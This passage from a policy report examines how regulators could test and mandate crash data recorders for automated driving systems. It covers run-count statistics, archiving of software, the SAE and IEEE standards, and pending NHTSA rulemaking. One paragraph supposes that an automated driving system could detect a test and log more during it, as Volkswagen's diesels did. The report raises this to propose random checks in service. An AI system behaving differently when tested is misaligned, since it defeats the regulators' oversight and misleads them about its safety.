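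Testers can measure positions, speeds and distances with outside instruments and read brake and steering commands from the car's wiring. They can't independently observe what the perception software concluded, because that information comes from the manufacturer's code. They can check it indirectly by rerunning the archived software on the logged inputs and comparing the resulting commands with those read from the wiring. If the commands match, the logged detections are probably the ones the car acted on.

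#### Whether the test itself is objective

The laboratory's method plays the same role as the dummy in the Chrysler case. If two laboratories can reach different answers from the same log, a manufacturer could cite the Chrysler decision to challenge the test. The regulator would therefore have to publish the reconstruction method in detail, including the software and the assumptions about factors like brake delay and tyre grip. It could then give several laboratories the same logs before the rule took effect, to check whether their answers agreed.

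The test compares two records of the same run, so it can give "identical results" even if the ADS behaves differently each time it encounters the same scene. A log can pass whether the car stops in time or hits the dummy. Chance could still affect the result if, for example, the recorder drops data only when the computer is busy, so the testers need many runs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a recorder produces a sufficient log in a share p of all events. The chance that it succeeds in n independent runs is pⁿ. If p is 95%, the chance of 58 successes in a row is 5.1%, and the chance of 59 is 4.8%. A recorder that passes all 59 runs has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is at least 95% reliable, because a less reliable one would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. In general, the number of runs must be at least

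n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Runs needed, all successful | Chance that a 99.9% reliable recorder passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 299 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5% |

A good recorder can fail such a test by bad luck. One that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the rule allowed one failure in 93 runs, which gives the same assurance that a recorder is at least 95% reliable, that recorder's chance of passing would rise to 76%.

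A pass mark that tolerates failures also fits poorly with US law, under which every vehicle is expected to meet a standard. NHTSA could instead require every log to pass, and treat 59 or 299 runs as the evidence a manufacturer should have before it certifies the vehicle. NHTSA would do its own runs on vehicles already in use, since it does not approve vehicles before sale.

The statistics apply only to the kinds of events the testers sample, so 59 runs of one scene don't show how well the recorder works in another. If a tenth of the sampled events involve pedestrians, 59 runs will include about six of them, and six successes show only that the recorder works for pedestrians at least 61% of the time. To show that it works at least 95% of the time for each of five types of event, the testers would need 59 successful runs of each, or 295 in total. The reports that companies already file are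 a sensible source for the catalogue of events. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS between June 2025, when the current reporting rules took effect, and the end of that year.

Reconstructing the runs would cost more than track time. If each reconstruction took one specialist a day, 299 runs would keep a team of ten busy for six weeks, so the laboratory would have to automate most of its work.

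A test is worth this trouble because even ordinary recorders seem to miss some crashes they should save. *Event Data Recorder Trigger Probability in the Crash Investigation Sampling System Database* (Watson, Bonugli and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often recorders had saved an event in real crashes. At a speed change of 8 km/h, the federal trigger, the probability was 87% to 99% for Toyotas. For other makes that followed the federal rule, in collisions between vehicles, it was 58% to 93%. Some of the shortfall may come from error in estimating the speed change, which matters most at the threshold. But a recorder that worked only 58% of the time would have a 4% chance of saving the event in all six test runs, so even a small test would probably expose it.

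### What staged events cannot cover

Hitting a soft dummy does not cut the power or start a fire, so the regulator would also need to check that logs survive real crash tests, as it does for ordinary recorders. A test run of a few minutes can include a tilted lidar but cannot reproduce the three weeks in which nobody noticed the tilt. The catalogue will contain only the kinds of events that somebody has thought of or reported.

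A vehicle might also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an ADS could similarly log more on a test track than in traffic. NHTSA could guard against this by fitting its reference recorders to some robotaxis in ordinary service and later asking the company for its logs of moments the agency picked at random.

#### Archived software

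Companies update driving software often, and a test result applies only to the version tested. The rule could require manufacturers to archive every version they release, with its learned weights, settings, maps and numerical libraries, and to keep working examples of the computers that ran it. An investigator could then rerun the software from a crash years later, or use a tool such as soid to ask what it would have done in different conditions. Testers could also feed stored sensor signals from earlier runs into each new version and check that the questions can still be answered from its log. This would cost much less than repeating the track tests.

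The Alliance would probably object, since it already warns that GTR 26 would expose trade secrets. An independent body could hold the archive and open it only for an official investigation or under a court order. To ensure that a company archives the software it actually uses, the vehicle could include a digest of its running software in every log.

#### Revising the list

Some gaps in the logs will become clear only when a real crash goes unexplained, as happened with the missing rudder positions on the Boeing 737s. The rule could require NHTSA to publish, every two years, the questions that investigators could not answer from the logs. For each question, NHTSA would have to propose a new data element or test scene, or explain why it did not.

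Each change would still have to go through public notice and comment, which can be slow, but a fixed timetable would stop the agency from leaving the list unchanged for twenty years, as it has with ordinary recorders.

#### Explaining gaps

The rule could require the company to state, after every reportable crash, which of the published questions it can answer from its log and why it cannot answer the others. If one of the questions were "Did the vehicle move again after the first impact?", Cruise could not have left the dragging out of its report without claiming not to know the answer or giving a false one.

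NHTSA could add this duty to the rule it is drafting to write its crash-reporting order into its regulations. The agency would also learn from the explanations which gaps are common. Explanations cannot restore lost data, though, and a company may not know that its perception software missed a pedestrian. So the duty works best alongside a requirement to keep images and some raw sensor data.

### Standards a rule could adopt

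Federal agencies often adopt industry standards by reference, and two such standards cover data recording for automated driving. SAE's J3197, first issued in 2020 and revised in 2021, describes a data logger for vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5. IEEE's 1616.1, published in 2023, describes a data storage system for automated driving, the same kind of recorder that UN rules require.

#### SAE J3197

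The J3197 logger saves data when it detects a crash or something like one. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, sets out the main triggers:

- The airbag system wakes up, or an airbag or similar device fires.
- The vehicle's forward speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, or its sideways speed by as much within 5 milliseconds.
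- The vehicle detects that it has hit a pedestrian.
- The rollover protection system wakes up.
- Some other event occurs that the manufacturer has chosen, such as the anti-lock brakes operating.

Chapman argues that the speed thresholds are so high that the logger may record only severe crashes. This criticism seems too harsh for forward impacts. NHTSA proposed the same threshold for ordinary recorders in 2004, then raised it to 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which takes a much heavier impact to reach. The criticism is fairer for side impacts, where the trigger requires an acceleration of about 4.5 times gravity, more than a slow sideswipe would produce.

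Pedestrian collisions are a borderline case for the speed trigger. In the earlier example, a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h loses about 2 km/h. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the car loses 0.4 km/h in 20 milliseconds, which is half the threshold. Braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 0.5 km/h, just enough to trigger the logger. The speed trigger would therefore tend to miss collisions in which the ADS had not braked for the pedestrian. The separate pedestrian trigger would fill this gap, but only in vehicles whose sensors can detect such a light impact.

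The minimum data includes the time, position, heading, and the ADS's commands to the brakes, steering and gears. The logger also saves four images a second covering the full field of view, labelled with the state of the traffic lights and the path and acceleration of every object the ADS identified. This short list is well chosen because it lets an investigator compare the camera images with the software's interpretation of them and the commands it then gave. Chapman points out that, apart from a passenger's emergency stop, nothing in the list shows when the ADS switched on or off. This is a serious omission at level 3, where control can pass to a person just before a crash.

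The recording window is also too short. SAE recommends recording five seconds before the event and up to 250 milliseconds of data from the impact and rollover sensors after it. It states that no facts show a longer recording would change any crash analysis, but the Tempe and Mountain View crashes suggest otherwise, because both sequences began more than five seconds before the impact. A recording that ended 250 milliseconds after the impact would also have missed all of the dragging in the Cruise case.

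NHTSA would run a legal risk if it only cited J3197. Like J3197, the document that specified the faulty dummy in the Chrysler case was an SAE recommended practice, and the court relied partly on an SAE committee's view that it was only a guide. SAE also describes J3197 as a guide, subject to change, and wrote it on the assumption that automated driving was not yet in commercial use. To make parts of J3197 binding, NHTSA would have to rewrite them as exact requirements.

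#### IEEE 1616.1

The IEEE standard covers what J3197 lacks. According to IEEE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023), the recorder stores "timestamped" flags. A flag can mark an event inside the driving system, such as a change of control, so it does not depend on an impact. The standard also defines data elements for levels 3, 4 and 5 and sets out how different users may use the data (IEEE, 2023). It specifies a lock for the vehicle's diagnostic port, which makes it harder to tamper with the recorder using a plug-in tool.

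The standard also lists the data elements that cars and vans use in both kinds of recorder. This helps people agree on names and formats but, as NHTSA pointed out about an earlier IEEE dictionary, such a list does not specify the minimum data a recorder must capture.

Adopting both standards would give the United States roughly the UN's design, with a list of events and a short burst of detailed data. Investigators could use J3197's images and IEEE's flags to answer most questions about who was driving, what the ADS noticed and how it responded. But neither standard is designed for re-execution, so a manufacturer that followed both would probably pass the log test on a vehicle's movements and fail it on the reasons for many of the ADS's decisions.

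### Where US action stands

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced the start of a rulemaking on how well an ADS must drive, which it expects to end in one or more safety standards. Morrison said the agency would first ask for comments on the "behavioral competencies" an ADS should have and on tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. NHTSA was at the same stage in 2020, when it issued *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, an advance notice that covered possible performance measures as well as mandatory reporting and disclosure.

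Neither the announcement nor Morrison's interview mentions a recorder. Adding one would be cheaper now than later, because a driving test already needs a track, dummies and accurate measurements of what happened. NHTSA could check the logs from the same runs at little extra cost. A recorder would also let the agency see whether vehicles drive as well in traffic as they did on the track.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's strategy for 2026 to 2030, *America Leads* (2026), points to other rules that could carry recording requirements. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the federal agency for lorry safety is drafting rules on how companies operate, inspect, repair and maintain automated lorries. Those rules would be a good place to require a dated entry for every sensor calibration, the evidence missing from the case of the tilted lidar.

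Exemptions are probably the quickest way to make data recording a binding duty, though only for vehicles that need an exemption. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA for the first time exempted purpose-built robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals for commercial use. NHTSA now sets the operating conditions for such exemptions in an authorisation that it can change as the technology develops, so it could revise a company's list of required data after a few months.

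#### Congress

Congress could order NHTSA to write a recorder rule. Souweidane (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, lists changes to the data reporting requirements for automated vehicles among the options for legislation. In early 2026 Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said at a hearing that it was time for Congress to adopt a national framework for autonomous vehicles (TTNews). Earlier attempts had stalled.

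A bill on reporting would not necessarily improve the logs, because companies can report only what their vehicles stored. To improve them, the bill would have to regulate recording directly, preferably by listing the questions that must be answerable from a log and letting NHTSA choose the data elements. A deadline alone may achieve little, as the slow progress of the 20-second rule for ordinary recorders shows.

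#### What the vote for GTR 26 requires

The United States voted for GTR 26 on 24 June 2026. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a global regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process and try to reach a final decision quickly. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress then and each year after that. The first report would come after June 2027. The agreement does not oblige the country to adopt the regulation.

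The annex on recorders should be among the easier parts to turn into American law, because a list of data elements is much more objective than a comparison with a careful human driver. The Alliance supported the vote but has several objections to the recorder provisions. The text gives "authorized entities" access to the data without defining them, and the Alliance fears that location data could appear on the vehicle's own screen. It also argues that the recorder data and safety documents together would give people suing a manufacturer in the United States extensive evidence. For an injured person, access to that evidence is a large part of the reason for having a recorder. The undefined term is a flaw, but NHTSA could define it.

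NHTSA would also have to invite public comment and estimate the costs, which the UN drafters acknowledged they had not quantified. The United States voted for a global pedestrian-safety regulation in 2008, but NHTSA did not propose a matching standard until 2024.
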